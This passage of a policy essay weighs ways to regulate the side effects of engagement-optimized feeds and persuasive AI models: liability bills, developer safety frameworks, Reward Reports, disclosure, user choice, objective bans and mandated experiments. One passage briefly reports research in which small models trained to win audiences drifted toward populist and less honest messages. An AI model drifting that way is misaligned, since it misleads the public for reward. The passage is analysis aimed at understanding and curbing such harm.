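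An agnostic ranker is close to that open case. If it reflects no view about what it promotes, a court might find less expression in it to protect. A pure engagement ranker would then be easier to regulate, and a platform that added rules against insults would strengthen its claim to protection. Few real feeds rank purely by engagement, though. X's formula combines predicted reactions with rules about content, so a company with such a feed could argue that all of it reflects editorial choices. A law that ordered platforms to demote hostile political posts would face a greater obstacle, because it would single out speech by its content.

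Proposals in Congress have focused on severe harm to individuals. A 2021 bill, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, would have removed immunity when a platform knowingly or recklessly made a personalized recommendation that contributed to physical or severe emotional injury. It did not pass. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which two senators introduced in November 2025, would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing recommenders to prevent foreseeable bodily injury or death. Neither bill would make a company liable for a general rise in distrust.

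States have gone further, mostly to protect children. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalized "addictive" feeds for minors, and in September 2025 an appeals court let most of California's law stand for now. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have penalized large platforms whose algorithms help violate civil rights laws against violence and intimidation. A Minnesota law that took effect in July 2025 comes closest to providing the information needed to investigate side effects, because it requires platforms to publish how their ranking uses people's judgments of quality and to describe experiments on 1,000 or more users.

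### What AI developers promise

Developers of large language models publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside abilities such as hacking. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o slightly above its threshold for medium persuasion risk. The second version, from April 2025, dropped persuasion as a tracked category. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

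The second version limits tracking to risks that are, among other things, severe and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow loss of honesty in campaigns may be neither instantaneous nor irremediable, even if it becomes large. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar limit, because it defines catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said the ability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

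The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI's own framework no longer tracks this risk, but the company agreed to assess it in Europe by signing the code.

All these policies focus on powerful models and on people who misuse them. The small open models that became more populist in *Moloch's Bargain* were far less powerful than the models these policies target. A campaign that trained one in the same way wouldn't need a developer's permission, and might never know that its messages had become less honest.

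### What a developer would write in a Reward Report

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document, called a Reward Report, that records what a system optimizes and what happens after its release. Existing documents describe a trained model or its data at one moment, but a Reward Report has a changelog, and the system's developers revisit it on a schedule or when something goes wrong.

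For a social media feed, the report would state the goal, how far ahead the system plans, and why the company chose a learning system over fixed rules. It would list *performance metrics*, which are part of the reward or which engineers use to tune it, such as the weights on likes and replies. It would also list *oversight metrics*, which the company watches but doesn't reward, such as the share of hostile political posts in people's feeds. Agnostic side effects would appear among these oversight metrics. The company would have to explain why it left each one out of the reward and why someone must monitor it.

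The report also covers three kinds of feedback. *Control feedback* is the system's response to what it observes, as when a feed changes its next post after a user clicks. *Behaviour feedback* changes the rule behind those responses, as when engineers retrain the ranker on last month's clicks. *Exogenous feedback* is a change in the world around the system in response to it, as when political parties write more attacks because attacks spread. Gilbert and colleagues consider exogenous feedback unavoidable because no reward function can include everything a system affects, so they ask for *update triggers*, such as a metric crossing a set limit or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit.

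In the earlier white paper by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, the report also lists the options that designers considered and rejected. If Facebook had kept such a report in 2020, it might have recorded the proposed fix for divisive content and Mark Zuckerberg's condition for launching it. A court could then see that the company had foreseen the harm and had an alternative, which a plaintiff would need to prove negligence.

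Reward reports seem to have been used little beyond demonstrations. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues wrote the published examples themselves, for a chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic project. Designers of the chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot 3, helped with its report. Large platforms publish some of the same information, such as X's ranking weights and the risk assessments required by the DSA.

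### Disclosing objectives

The best argument for mandatory disclosure is that it costs little and leaves the government out of decisions about speech. Outsiders learned how much weight X's ranking formula gave a reply because the company published the weights. Before that, they could only guess why quarrels spread. Disclosure can also embarrass a company into changing a formula it would struggle to defend in public.

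Publishing a ranker's formula does not fully explain its behaviour, which also depends on its training data, and it makes the formula easier to game. In the United States, companies can also object that a disclosure law forces them to speak. X won an appeal on this ground in 2024 against a California law that required platforms to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism.

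Disclosure combined with negligence liability can also discourage companies from studying the harm their systems cause. A company that records how its feed affects hostility creates evidence against itself, while one that never checks can say the harm was unforeseeable. Gilbert and colleagues want documentation to make harm foreseeable, but this works only if the law also penalizes companies for failing to investigate.

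### Leaving it to users

Letting users choose how their feeds are ranked is the remedy that interferes least with speech. People want different things from politics, and a regulator has no obvious right to decide how much political argument they should see. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.

An EU official said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalized feed, according to Világgazdaság. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), so that would be about 340,000 people. Use may be low because people like personalized feeds, because the alternative is poor, or because it is hard to find. A Dutch court addressed the last possibility in October 2025, when it ordered Meta to make its non-profiled feeds easier to reach and to stop switching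 users back to the profiled version.

Even a prominent option to switch feeds could leave much of the side effect in place, because political parties would still write for the feeds of everyone who didn't switch. Users also have no reason to consider the harm their feed does to others, much as a driver choosing a car has little reason to consider its exhaust. A chronological feed may not be better for public debate either, since users who had one in the 2020 Facebook experiment saw more untrustworthy content.

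### Restricting certain objectives

If a company won't change a harmful objective, a legislature can forbid it. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Martin reports that officials told journalists the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. According to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*, penalties could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, but the final scope and timing are uncertain. The argument for such a rule is strong when users are children, because the rule doesn't require them to understand a settings menu.

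The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a platform could give 1% of the score to survey answers and keep its ranking almost unchanged. A stricter rule would need to cap the weight of engagement, but companies could then give more weight to another signal that tracks it. Limits on planning ahead have a similar weakness. Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy* suggests restricting some uses to systems that learn from stored data and update only occasionally. This would slow the feedback between a system and its users, but repeated tests of new versions could still favour long-term influence.

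Restricting adults' political content is more dangerous. A government that can forbid ranking systems from promoting conflict can use that power against protests. Training models to win votes would also be hard to ban without restricting ordinary campaigning, since parties have always tested slogans and kept the ones that worked.

### Requiring experiments

A legislature could require platforms to measure side effects before and after a major change. The Interconnects essay cites medical trials, which compare a new treatment with the current standard of care. For a feed, a company would randomly assign users to the new or old ranker, then survey both groups about their views of people on the other political side.

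Large platforms have an advantage in measuring small effects. A company would need about 21,500 completed surveys in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, the reduction in polarization that Stray and colleagues found. That would be a huge study for a university, but the two groups together would be only about one in a thousand users of a platform with 45 million. Staggering a launch across countries could also show how authors adapt.

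Platforms already run such experiments for their own purposes, and one at TikTok shows why outsiders should supervise them. TikTok withheld protections against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users, according to a company review that Bloomberg reported and Martin describes. The group included a 16-year-old who had viewed a stream of videos about sadness and suicide and took his own life in 2022. The review doesn't establish that the missing protections caused his death. Still, an ethics board would probably have asked why the group was so large, whether it needed to include children, and when the company would end the test.

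Companies could also choose flattering outcomes to measure, or stop measuring when the results looked good. A regulator could prevent much of this by approving the outcomes in advance and requiring companies to publish every result. But it could not make an experiment large enough to detect very rare violence, and small campaigns with a few weeks before an election could not run such trials at all.

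Even so, this approach is arguably the one to start with for large platforms, because without measurements a regulator can't tell whether a disclosed objective does harm, whether a restriction reduced that harm, or whether the feed that users can switch to is any better.
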